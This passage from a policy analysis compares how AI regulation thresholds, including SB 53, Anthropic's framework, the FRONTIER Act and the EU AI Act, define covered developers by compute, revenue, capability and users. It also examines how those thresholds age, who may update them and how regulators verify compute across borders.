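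The legislature narrowed SB 53's coverage with amendments that raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB53 APCP analysis* (2025).

### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals aimed mainly at the US federal government. A "Covered Developer" would be one that meets this test:

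training compute above 10^25 FLOP **and** (AI revenue above $500 million a year **or** AI research spending above $1 billion a year)

In its 2025 transparency proposal, Anthropic suggested about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending as an alternative to its $100 million revenue figure. The newer version raises the revenue figure and drops capital spending.

The "or" in the brackets covers a laboratory that spends heavily but has no sales, which SB 53's revenue test misses. The framework counts only "AI-derived revenue", whereas California counts gross revenue from any product. The framework includes no method for separating the two, which would be difficult for a software company that adds AI features to an existing subscription.

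One disadvantage of the framework is that it has no lighter tier. A laboratory that trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, spent $900 million a year on research and sold little would have no duties under it, whereas SB 53 would impose at least its lighter duties.

Companies that meet the size and compute criteria would have to test their models, and the results would help determine what they must publish. They would have to publish a system card, which describes a model's abilities and test results, when they release a covered model that is materially more capable in a dangerous area than their earlier ones, or one of similar ability with materially weaker safeguards. Anthropic adds that a capability threshold may make sense for coverage too, if dangerous models come to need less compute. It wants a government agency to review the coverage criteria at least once a year.

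The draft bill that Politico published in October, which sets a high bar for blocking a model, grew out of this framework. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the bill "represents the proposals" in the framework. On November 5, Baker Botts still described the text as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals in Congress. Anthropic has promised revisions, and no member of Congress is known to have introduced the bill.

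### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced on July 23, 2026. It grew out of their June discussion draft, which placed its binding requirements on companies that had more than $500 million in annual revenue and had trained the most powerful models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) replaces this test with three tiers.

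| Tier | Compute | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added at this tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | over 10^26 | no minimum | no minimum | report with each new frontier model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | over 10^26 | over $50 million | at least $1 billion | published safety framework, yearly independent audit, registration, reports on internal use |
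| Very large frontier developer | over 10^26 | over $5 billion | at least $10 billion | continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

On the first day of each month, a developer checks its revenue and spending, combined with those of its affiliates. This largely removes the delay in California's calendar-year test. If Anthropic had met the compute test, it would probably have become "large" during 2024, when its revenue passed $50 million and its research spending very likely passed $1 billion. Under SB 53's revenue threshold, it would first have counted as large in 2026.

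The top tier shows how sensitive a joint test can be. Anthropic's revenue for the 36 months before January 1, 2026 was

$41 million + $386 million + $4,585 million = $5,012 million

That is $12 million above the threshold. Its operating costs in 2024 and 2025 came to about $16 billion, so it would also have met the spending test if a little over 60% of that had gone to development. The definition covers training, modification, security and evaluation but does not mention answering customers' questions, so whether the company met the test depends on how it divides its computing costs between the two.

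The bill counts amounts "paid or incurred", however the company records them, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by spreading the cost of its chips over several years.

The bill's definition of "affiliate" also appears to contain a drafting mistake. All three of its descriptions refer to control through an intermediary. Read literally, the definition excludes a parent company that owns a laboratory directly, so the parent's revenue would not count, but it includes a parent that owns the same laboratory through a holding company. SB 53 covers both arrangements. A court might read the bill as covering both too, but Congress could fix the problem by adding "directly or".

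### A laboratory with no revenue

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a 2026 analysis from the Canary Institute, praises the FRONTIER Act for closing what it calls the "Ilya loophole". The name refers to Ilya Sutskever, whose company SSI had a reported value of $32 billion and had published only a few hundred words on its website. Under the June draft's revenue test, a highly valued laboratory with little revenue could train frontier models without having to meet any of the bill's requirements. The July bill has no revenue minimum in its lowest tier.

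The bill closes only part of the gap. The public report is due only when a developer makes a model available to others, as under SB 53. A laboratory that kept its model to itself would have to report incidents but would not have to publish anything in advance. Spending $5 billion on research wouldn't move it into the "large" tier, because that tier also requires revenue.

If interest counts as revenue, it might make up for this. A laboratory with $1 billion in the bank at 4% annual interest earns $120 million over three years, well above the $50 million minimum. Requiring companies to meet only one of the two tests at this tier would cover the laboratory whether or not interest counts, but it would also cover a company that had trained a frontier model and had $60 million in sales over three years, even if it did very little AI research.

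### From coverage to an emergency order

The FRONTIER Act also has an intervention trigger. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, including a model in internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could challenge an order after it was issued, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the government to go to court first.

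This power applies to every frontier developer, but only the outside organisations that assess very large developers would have to refer an imminent risk to the Secretary, within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that about five companies count as very large developers. For other frontier developers, the government would depend mostly on incident reports after something had gone wrong.

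The compute threshold also limits Commerce's emergency power. A very capable model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations is not a "frontier model" under the bill, so Commerce could not use the emergency order against it even if it belonged to one of the five largest developers. The bill's broader definition of an incident includes loss of control without injury, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face, but only if the models involved had exceeded 10^26 operations.

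The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. *Congress moves at tech pace* recommends the reverse.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, the Science Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that on September 17 Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the parts of his AI package could be combined for a floor vote in December. It is unclear whether the hearing took place, and there is no sign that the House has passed the bill. If the bill became law, it would override state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says this part is aimed at laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois.

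### The Senate draft

Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been working on a separate Senate bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce it the following week. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a legal duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state laws.

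In mid-October, The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* still referred to a draft. The senators do not appear to have published the text by early December. Without it, nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether the duty of care would apply to a few companies or hundreds. The scope matters more here than in a transparency law because a duty of care could expose a company to expensive lawsuits.

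### Two out of six in California

The proposed *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026) combines more tests than any of these bills. It is a ballot initiative, which voters could adopt directly if its supporters gathered enough signatures. The amended text, which Oldham submitted in January, defines a "Frontier AI Company" as a company that meets three conditions.

The company must do substantial frontier research in California, either by having its main research site there or by employing at least 100 people there on frontier AI. It must control or develop a system above a "Frontier Capability Threshold". And it must meet at least two of six tests of scale:

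- a valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business
- more than $1 billion in capital raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year in AI research spending
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI-enabled products or services
- training compute above 10^26 operations, or a figure later set by regulation
- more than 500 employees worldwide in AI work

Requiring two of the six tests is stricter than requiring any one and looser than requiring all six. A company can qualify through any of 15 pairs. The rich laboratory without revenue would qualify on valuation and capital alone, and a company with an efficient model could qualify on revenue and research without reaching 10^26 operations. Some tests overlap, though. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars will often have a valuation above $10 billion, so meeting both tests is weaker evidence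 than meeting two unrelated ones.

A new state commission would define the capability threshold and review it at least once a year. Until the commission defines it, a system would meet an interim threshold by exceeding 10^26 training operations, passing professional examinations in at least three fields such as law and medicine, or working on complex tasks for more than 48 hours without human intervention. The examinations fit the initiative's concern with jobs better than its concern with weapons. The 48-hour test measures how long the system runs, so it isn't comparable with METR's time horizons.

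The California condition is the easiest to avoid, because a developer could put its main laboratory in another state and keep 99 researchers in San Francisco. The initiative also excludes models released under an open licence that allows unrestricted use, although a company already covered by the initiative would have to assess the risks before publishing one. The initiative does not appear to have become law, and it is unclear whether it ever qualified for a ballot.

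### The dispute over 10^25

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, is the most prominent critic of Anthropic's coverage test. The quarrel began in October 2025, when he accused the company of "regulatory capture", or using regulation to protect itself from competitors. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

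A year later, Sacks wrote that Anthropic's draft bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On November 30 he added that the costs would fall more heavily on smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the compute of leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOPs, about 100 times the proposed threshold. Anthropic answers that the size tests exclude start-ups and that a higher compute threshold would miss strong models.

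The framework's text supports Anthropic's position on small companies. A start-up that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, earned $50 million from AI and spent $200 million on research would have no duties. It would be above the 10^25 compute threshold but below both size thresholds, which are also part of the definition.

Sacks's "eventually" is more plausible, because as compute gets cheaper, almost any well-funded start-up will be able to afford 10^25 operations. Coverage will then depend almost entirely on the size tests. The framework adjusts the revenue threshold for inflation, but AI sales have grown much faster than prices. A company with $60 million in AI revenue that tripled its sales every year would reach $540 million in two years. It would no longer be a small business, so "most of Silicon Valley" is still an exaggeration.

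Like SB 53, the framework leaves open whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model must count the original training compute. If so, the framework would cover a software company with $600 million in AI revenue that fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B, even if it had never built a frontier model. This is the best support for Sacks's claim in the framework's text, and a rule like the EU's one-third test for modified models would address most of it.

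All of this assumes the bill keeps the framework's size tests. Anthony Cimino of Anthropic, quoted by thezvi, calls the draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language", but a later version could easily change the tests.

Anthropic's second claim is stronger for rules about models than for rules about companies. If Sam McCandlish is right that most of the Claude models of 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, Sacks's figure of 10^27 applies only to the largest training runs. Under a 10^26 threshold, Anthropic wouldn't have to report most of those models before release even if the law covered the company, and the Commerce Department couldn't suspend them under the FRONTIER Act.

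If a law relies on compute alone, lowering the threshold to cover efficient models also brings in small firms. Adding a minimum for revenue or research spending excludes those firms, so the legislature can lower the compute threshold without burdening them.

### Five difficult cases

The table below describes five hypothetical models, each the largest its developer has trained. All five are equally good at breaking into well-defended computer systems, so a rule that leaves out any of them misses a dangerous model.

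| Case | Training compute | AI revenue per year | AI research per year | Use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unreleased model at a large laboratory | 3 × 10^26 | $10 billion | $8 billion | inside the company |
| Efficient frontier model | 5 × 10^25 | $2 billion | $3 billion | 60 million users |
| Model at a rich laboratory without revenue | 2 × 10^26 | none | $2 billion | inside the company |
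| Foreign developer's open-weight model | 4 × 10^24 | $100 million | $300 million | unknown number of copies |
| Small firm's distilled model | 10^23 | $5 million | $3 million | 2,000 customers |

The next table applies each trigger separately, then two of the combinations.

| Trigger | Unreleased | Efficient | No revenue | Foreign open-weight | Distilled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute above 10^26 | yes | no | yes | no | no |
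| Tested capability | if tested | if tested | if tested | if tested | if tested |
| Estimated harm | disputed | disputed | disputed | probably | disputed |
| Designation | if officials know of it | probably | if officials know of it | probably | unlikely |
| Revenue above $500 million | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Research above $1 billion | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| 45 million users | no | yes | no | nobody can tell | no |
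| SB 53's heavier duties (compute and revenue) | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Anthropic's framework (10^25 and either size test) | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

The large laboratory's model meets every test based on money or compute, so both combinations cover it before release. A threshold based on user numbers doesn't, because the model has no outside users. An estimate of harm would depend on how likely the model is to escape or how easily someone could steal it. Officials can't designate a model if they don't know it exists.

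SB 53 doesn't apply to the efficient model because the law requires both a revenue threshold and a compute threshold to be met. The developer earns four times the revenue threshold, but the model used only half the required compute. The framework covers the model because of the lower compute threshold. Officials could easily notice a model with 60 million users, though the developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk low.

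Compute and research-spending triggers both cover the laboratory without revenue. SB 53 imposes only its lighter duties on the laboratory, whereas the framework covers it fully because of its research budget. Because the model is secret, designation and harm estimates face the same difficulties as in the first case.

The foreign developer is below every financial and compute threshold, and nobody can count the copies of its model. Officials could still find and test the model, because anyone can download its parameters. The estimated harm is probably high, since users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't withdraw the model. A later section covers whether an authority could enforce anything against the developer.

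The small firm's model is the hardest to find. A capability test would identify it, but no one would have a reason to order one under either combination, and a firm with 2,000 customers is unlikely to attract an official's attention. The harm is hard to estimate because most of the customers may be harmless, but one skilled attacker would be enough to cause it.

A legislature could cover the last two models by keeping Anthropic's formula for routine duties and letting an authority designate any other model that scores high enough on a published test of hacking or biology. The foreign model would probably qualify soon after its release, and the distilled one as soon as a customer or researcher reported what it could do. Adding another size test with "or" would not cover either model, because their developers are small by every measure.

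## How fast each trigger goes out of date

A trigger can go out of date in three ways. Its number can become wrong, as when a revenue threshold meant for the biggest developers starts to cover medium-sized ones. The test it relies on can stop distinguishing between models, as when every new model gets nearly full marks. Or its concept can stop covering what the law was meant to regulate, as when a law applies to search engines and people start asking chatbots instead. An official with the right powers can replace a number fairly quickly, but a new test takes longer to build, and a new concept usually requires a new law.

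Training-compute thresholds have become outdated in two ways. The number is outdated because better algorithms need less compute to reach the same ability, and compute itself has become a worse measure because reinforcement learning and distillation add ability that barely shows in the training total. The alternative triggers have other weaknesses.

### Tests that models outgrow

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025. The best model at the time solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer separate the best models. Epoch had corrected the problem set in between, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't explain most of the gap. The best comparable score on ARC-AGI-3 also rose, from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7%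 in early September.

Benchmarks can saturate faster than laws are reviewed. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the law's first review of its definitions is due by January 1, 2027, about 15 months later. If SB 53 had used FrontierMath Tier 4 as its trigger, the benchmark would have saturated before the first review.

A trigger can still work after models saturate its test. Suppose a law covers every model that solves at least half of a set of hacking tasks, because experts consider that level dangerous. If all the leading models later solve 98%, the law still covers them and still excludes a weak model that solves 10%. Saturation is a problem when the law is meant to identify the most advanced models, or when the legislature wants to add a higher threshold. A leak of the test answers is worse, because a weak model trained on them can pass too.

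An index that combines many benchmarks can stay useful after any one of them becomes too easy. Under the formula for such an index, with a slope of 1, a model 4 points above a benchmark's difficulty should score 98.2%, and one 5 points above it should score 99.3%. On a 43-problem test, the difference is about half a problem, so the results barely show which model is better. The operator can then add a harder benchmark and run it on models that already have an index value. Their results place the new benchmark on the old scale, so a legal threshold on that scale keeps its meaning. But recalculating the index can shift old values slightly, so a model close to the threshold could change status without any change to the model or the law.

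The score that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed for the EU has less room to grow. A model with perfect marks on all four benchmarks would get

2.60 + 3.27 + 2.30 + 1.98 − 5.25 = 4.90

The example threshold is GPT-4o's score of 0.99. GPT-4o is a poor stand-in for the most advanced models of 2026, so the Commission would need a newer reference model. Once leading models' scores approached 4.90, it would also need new benchmarks and weights.

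A threshold expressed in words can last much longer than a test. "Helps a novice build a known biological weapon" describes the same danger in 2026 as it did in 2023. In cybersecurity, when the model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, OpenAI built a harder test from newer software flaws and kept its definition of the Critical level. A legislature could do the same by defining the ability in the statute and letting an agency choose the tests.

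The agency would have to validate each new test. It could check that people with the relevant skill pass and people without it fail, then run the old and new tests on the same models to see whether the results agree near the threshold. Validation is fairly easy for hacking tests. For biological weapons tests, it may require a new uplift study with human volunteers, and models may improve again before the study ends. Until the new test is ready, officials would have to rely on the outdated one or on expert judgement.

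The meaning of a threshold's wording can also change. OpenAI's Critical level refers to attacks on "well-defended" systems, which will become harder to attack as their owners use AI to find flaws. A model will then have to be more capable to reach the threshold, which is reasonable if the aim is to prevent actual damage. For AI research, OpenAI instead uses a fixed baseline, comparing a model's effect with the pace of progress in 2024.

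### Revenue, users and estimated harm

A fixed revenue threshold can quickly look outdated next to the revenues of the leading AI companies. The table compares California's $500 million threshold with Anthropic's revenue, from its IPO filing, and OpenAI's annualised revenue, as stated by its finance chief, Sarah Friar. OpenAI's figures are unaudited run rates, so the two companies' columns aren't strictly comparable.

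| Year | Anthropic's revenue | Multiple of $500 million | OpenAI's annualised revenue (unaudited) | Multiple of $500 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $41 million | 0.1 | $2 billion | 4 |
| 2024 | $386 million | 0.8 | $6 billion | 12 |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion | 9 | over $20 billion | over 40 |

Whether the $500 million revenue threshold is now too low depends on its purpose. SB 53 is meant to put its heavier duties on "well-resourced" companies. A company with that much revenue can still afford to write a safety framework, so for this purpose the threshold goes out of date only as fast as prices rise. At 3% inflation a year, it would lose half its real value in about 23 years. If the purpose were to identify the industry's leaders, the threshold would already be badly out of date, because a company with a fortieth of OpenAI's revenue would qualify.

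Inflation slowly lowers the real value of a revenue threshold unless lawmakers adjust it. Bommasani and colleagues mention an American labour law that exempts many businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from keeping certain records. Congress set that amount in 1989 and did not index it to inflation. Prices have more than doubled since then, so the law now covers businesses that are smaller in real terms than those it covered in 1989.

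User numbers have grown almost as fast as revenue. Sam Altman put ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide at 100 million in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025, figures that come only from OpenAI. In the EU, the published average number of monthly ChatGPT search users rose more than sixteenfold in just under two years, to 185.6 million. But population limits this growth, and with about 450 million people in the EU, the European figure can't triple again.

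The Digital Services Act's threshold should age slowly, because a service that reaches a tenth of Europeans will matter as much in 2030 as it does now. The concept of a search engine has aged faster, since the Commission needed ten months to decide that ChatGPT was one. The concept of an active user may also go out of date if people send AI agents to search for them, because one person could then generate thousands of queries a day without visiting the service.

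Thresholds for estimated harm, such as fifty deaths or $1 billion in damage, hardly go out of date, although inflation gradually reduces the real value of the dollar figure. The estimates go out of date much faster, because a new tool for the model, a new way around its safeguards or a better defence can change the probability of an attack within weeks. Designations have a similar problem, since each is based on what officials thought of a model on a particular day.

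### Thresholds that move by themselves

A legislature can write a rule that adjusts the threshold automatically. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), by Kumar and Manning, describes a "frontier-connected" threshold, which depends on the largest model trained so far. Every three months, the regulator would look up that model's training compute. The rule would then cover any model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth of that amount. Kumar and Manning also model a narrower version, with a cutoff of about a third, and a wider one, with a cutoff of about 1/32.

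Suppose the largest model so far took 5 × 10^26 operations. The threshold for the next three months is then 5 × 10^25, and a company that trains a model with 10^26 operations is covered. If a rival then trains a model with 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26 for the next period. The first company could then train an identical, equally dangerous model and be exempt. A company planning a long training run also can't know whether it will be covered, because that depends on what its rivals do.

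Leading developers often keep their compute totals secret. They could report the totals to the regulator in confidence, but the regulator would have to publish the threshold, and anyone could multiply it by ten to find the leader's total. Rounding the threshold would only partly hide that total. The threshold could also never fall, because it depends on the largest model trained to date. If developers moved to smaller and more efficient training runs, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-5, the threshold would stay where the older, larger run had put it.

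Another approach is to set the threshold in "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. In an example from Pistillo and colleagues, the threshold is 10^25 operations at the 2023 level of efficiency, so the actual number of operations needed to reach it would fall as algorithms improved. They point out that there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute, because the result depends on which measure of performance one uses to track efficiency. The adjustment would also not account for better defences, which can make a given ability less dangerous.

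These two rules move a threshold in opposite directions. The table starts both at 10^26 operations. It assumes that the largest training run grows fourfold each year (Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate) and that efficiency triples each year.

| Rule | What it holds steady | Threshold after three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed number | the number of operations | 10^26 |
| Tied to the largest training run | the distance from the largest run | 6.4 × 10^27 |
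| Effective compute | roughly, the ability of a model at the threshold | 3.7 × 10^24 |

After three years the two moving thresholds differ by a factor of about 1,700. A law meant to follow the few most advanced models needs the rising threshold, while a law meant to find every model that could help someone make a weapon needs the falling one. On Heim and Koessler's reading, the EU's AI Act needs a rising threshold because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. They add that a threshold below the frontier might be justified later if society adapts too slowly to more capable models.

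Instead of setting a fixed threshold, a law could cover, for example, the ten developers that spend the most on AI research. The list would stay the same length however much the industry grew, which would suit a regulator with limited staff. But if two companies on the list merged, the company in eleventh place would join it even if its own work had not changed. The regulator would also need spending figures from companies outside the top ten to draw up the ranking. And the law would cover only ten companies even if 15 had dangerous models.

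Anthropic's framework indexes its revenue threshold to inflation, so a company can predict next year's threshold fairly well and no single rival can move it. Inflation indexing is a good way to keep a small-company exemption from shrinking, but it doesn't keep a list of leading developers short when the industry's revenue triples in a year.

### Who may change a threshold

When a threshold doesn't adjust itself, someone has to change it, and laws differ greatly in who may do so.

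| Law or bill | Who can change the threshold | How |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Secretary of Commerce | updates "as needed on a regular basis" |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | a California state agency | yearly regulations |
| SB 53 | California Legislature | new law, after a yearly recommendation from the Department of Technology |
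| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Commerce Department | regulation, upwards only |

Article 51(3) of the AI Act, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for reasons such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission can also supplement the benchmarks and indicators. It makes these changes through delegated acts, which let it change certain parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. Under Article 97, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. A new threshold could therefore take effect about three to six months after the Commission adopts it.

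California's procedure is much slower. The Department of Technology makes recommendations to the legislature once a year. It must first consult academics, companies, the open-source community and public bodies, and it must match federal definitions as far as the law's purpose allows. An ordinary California law passed in 2027 takes effect on January 1, 2028, so even if the legislature acted promptly on the first recommendations, the change would normally take effect 27 months after Governor Newsom signed SB 53.

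The legislature considered faster ways to update the rules. The version of SB 1047 summarised by the California Legislature would have required a state agency to issue binding regulations by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General redefine a large developer, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said this would keep the bill "responsive to technological advancements". The legislature later removed this power to meet opponents' concerns. The committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) uses the same phrase for the department's yearly advice, although advice can't change anything by itself.

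There are good reasons to leave such decisions to a legislature. An agency with wide discretion could extend a law to companies that legislators had meant to exclude, or exempt companies that the current administration favoured. Developers also plan large training runs well in advance and want to know which rules will apply. The California Legislature expected SB 53's coverage to become outdated and chose to address that through another law. SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

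*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, notes that California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. All three states' laws use the same $500 million revenue figure, so if one state updated it, the laws would differ until the others followed. That gives each state a reason to wait, and it is an argument for one federal definition.

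### What has changed so far

No government appears to have used a power to update a compute or revenue threshold in a frontier AI law. The Secretary of Commerce could have replaced the interim threshold in President Biden's executive order. In September 2024, more than ten months after the order, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement the order's reporting duties. The interim threshold was still in place when President Trump revoked the order four months later.

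The EU's AI Act took effect in August 2024, and there is no sign that the Commission has since changed the threshold of 10^25 operations. In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note gave less priority to the criteria for systemic risk, which suggests that the Commission was more concerned with the number than with whether compute was still the right measure. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months.

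Thresholds have changed much more readily before a law was final. California's legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million over about seven weeks in the summer of 2025. New York replaced its original test, the cost of compute, with a revenue threshold. Once a law is in force, those who would gain or lose from a change know exactly which side of the new threshold they will be on, which makes agreement harder even if the procedure is the same.

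Updating a threshold can take years, as it did in American banking law. Bommasani and colleagues describe a rule that puts banks with more than $250 billion in assets under stricter federal supervision. Congress set the threshold at $50 billion in 2010 and raised it only after eight years of complaints from medium-sized banks.

### Slow procedures and slow decisions

When a trigger's numerical threshold gradually goes out of date, slow amendment can account for most of the error. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* cites a doubling of algorithmic efficiency every 16 months and warns that SB 53 will need updating "time and time again". At that rate, the compute needed for a given ability would fall to about a third of its original level in the 27 months before California's first realistic chance to change its threshold. It would fall to about a tenth if the compute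 needed halved every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024. If an agency corrected the threshold every three months, efficiency would rise by only about 30% between corrections, even at the faster rate.

Faster amendment helps less with the other kinds of ageing. An agency that updated its compute threshold every week would still miss a small model distilled from a large one, because no compute threshold can separate that model from thousands of harmless ones of the same size. Raising the pass mark on a saturated test doesn't help either, so the test has to be replaced. This is why Bommasani and colleagues want governments to be able to replace the metric as well as adjust the threshold. SB 53's yearly review could lead to a new metric, since the department may recommend changes to the whole definition. The Commission can add benchmarks and indicators, but changing the basis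 for the EU's presumption would probably require amending the Act.

The EU's experience also suggests that the formal procedure often isn't the cause of delay. The Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that they took effect on July 27, 2026, postponing many duties for high-risk AI systems but leaving the duties for general-purpose models in place. A full legislative amendment thus took about eight months, while the compute threshold apparently stayed the same for more than two years, even though the Commission could have changed it by a quicker route.

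One likely reason is that the Commission would first have to decide which way to move the threshold. Erben and colleagues want to raise it to 10^26 operations so that the EU can concentrate on the most advanced models. But efficient models are becoming more capable, which is a reason to keep the threshold where it is or lower it. A faster procedure would not resolve this disagreement, or the tension Bertuzzi describes between adapting quickly and giving companies predictable rules.

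A deadline for reviews might help more. Pistillo and colleagues cite a survey of American federal agencies in which all said periodic reviews had improved their rules at least some of the time, especially when the science or technology was changing. Agencies were more likely to carry out a review if the law specified how often. Pistillo and colleagues also suggest that Congress could let an agency put a new threshold into effect before taking public comments.

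A legislature could require the agency to decide each year whether to change the threshold and to publish its reasons, even when it changes nothing. To protect developers, a new threshold could apply only to training runs that begin at least six months later, so that no company becomes covered halfway through a run. By default, the threshold could move each year by a published formula unless the agency explains why it should not. The agency would then have to act to keep the old threshold, which under most current laws stays in place if the agency does nothing.

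## What regulators can verify and enforce across borders

Keeping a threshold up to date helps little if regulators can't find out which models exceed it. Regulators can demand documents from a domestic developer, question its staff and take it to court. If the developer is abroad, regulators may have only public information, and the developer may have no assets in their country that they could seize.

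Developers hold most of the evidence, even when the regulator is in their own country. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law. Companies, which have much of the technical expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims. A foreign regulator can do only part of this checking.

| Trigger | Who holds the evidence | What a foreign regulator can learn without the developer | What it could do after a refusal |
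| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | the developer, and any cloud company it rents from | roughly how large the developer's data centres are | ask the cloud company, or presume the model is above the line |
| Tested capability | the developer before release, anyone with access afterwards | how the public version performs, or everything if the model is open-weight | treat the model as above the pass mark until tests show otherwise |
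| Estimated harm | the developer for the model, governments for likely attackers | who might misuse the model, but little about safeguards inside the company | use the high end of the estimate |
| Designation | the authority itself | whatever tests and public reports show | designate on that evidence and let the developer contest it |
| Revenue or research spending | the developer, its auditors and its tax authority | published accounts, if there are any | presume the company is large until it produces audited figures |
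| Number of users | the company that offers the service | survey and traffic estimates, but nothing about private copies | designate on the estimate |

The last column lists powers that a law could grant. A presumption is useful in every row because it puts a developer that stays silent at a disadvantage, but only if the developer wants something from the country concerned.

### Checking compute from outside

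*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examines the EU AI Act, President Biden's revoked executive order and Britain's voluntary approach. All three rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. The paper then sorts 20 possible checks and controls by readiness. The ratings are Ansari's own reading of the published research, so they are less certain than ratings from a panel of engineers would be.

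| Readiness | Meaning | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Currently deployable | working systems or prototypes exist | cloud billing records, power monitoring, data-centre inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | needs engineering but no basic research | identity checks on large cloud customers, locating chips by signal delay, a chip registry |
| Requires research and development | plausible, but no working prototype | counting operations on the chip, proof of training, remote off-switches |
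| Speculative | an idea without a clear route to a product | training runs that need cryptographic approval from several governments |

Cloud records are the best existing source of data on training compute, because cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour. But each company's records cover only its own customers, so a developer with its own data centre doesn't appear in them. Splitting a run among several providers also hides its total size unless they share their records. Ansari cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, an open model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, could have looked like 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each.

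Software can also flag likely training runs from their power use and network traffic. In one experiment it identified AI training with 95% accuracy. If it were equally accurate for every kind of job, and 20 of 1,000 large jobs were training runs, it would find 19 of them and wrongly flag 49 others. No one has systematically tested how it performs when a customer disguises a run.

These methods need a cooperative cloud company. A foreign government can watch a data centre from outside by detecting its heat from satellites or estimating its electricity use. This shows roughly how much computing the owner could do, but not whether the owner did one training run of 10^26 operations, ten of 10^25, or none because the chips were serving customers. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training.

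Locating a chip is easier. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no further away than

300,000 km per second × 0.005 seconds = 1,500 km

Ansari cites two researchers, Brass and Aarne, who think a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The network could show that a chip sold to Singapore had moved to another continent, but not what the chip was computing.

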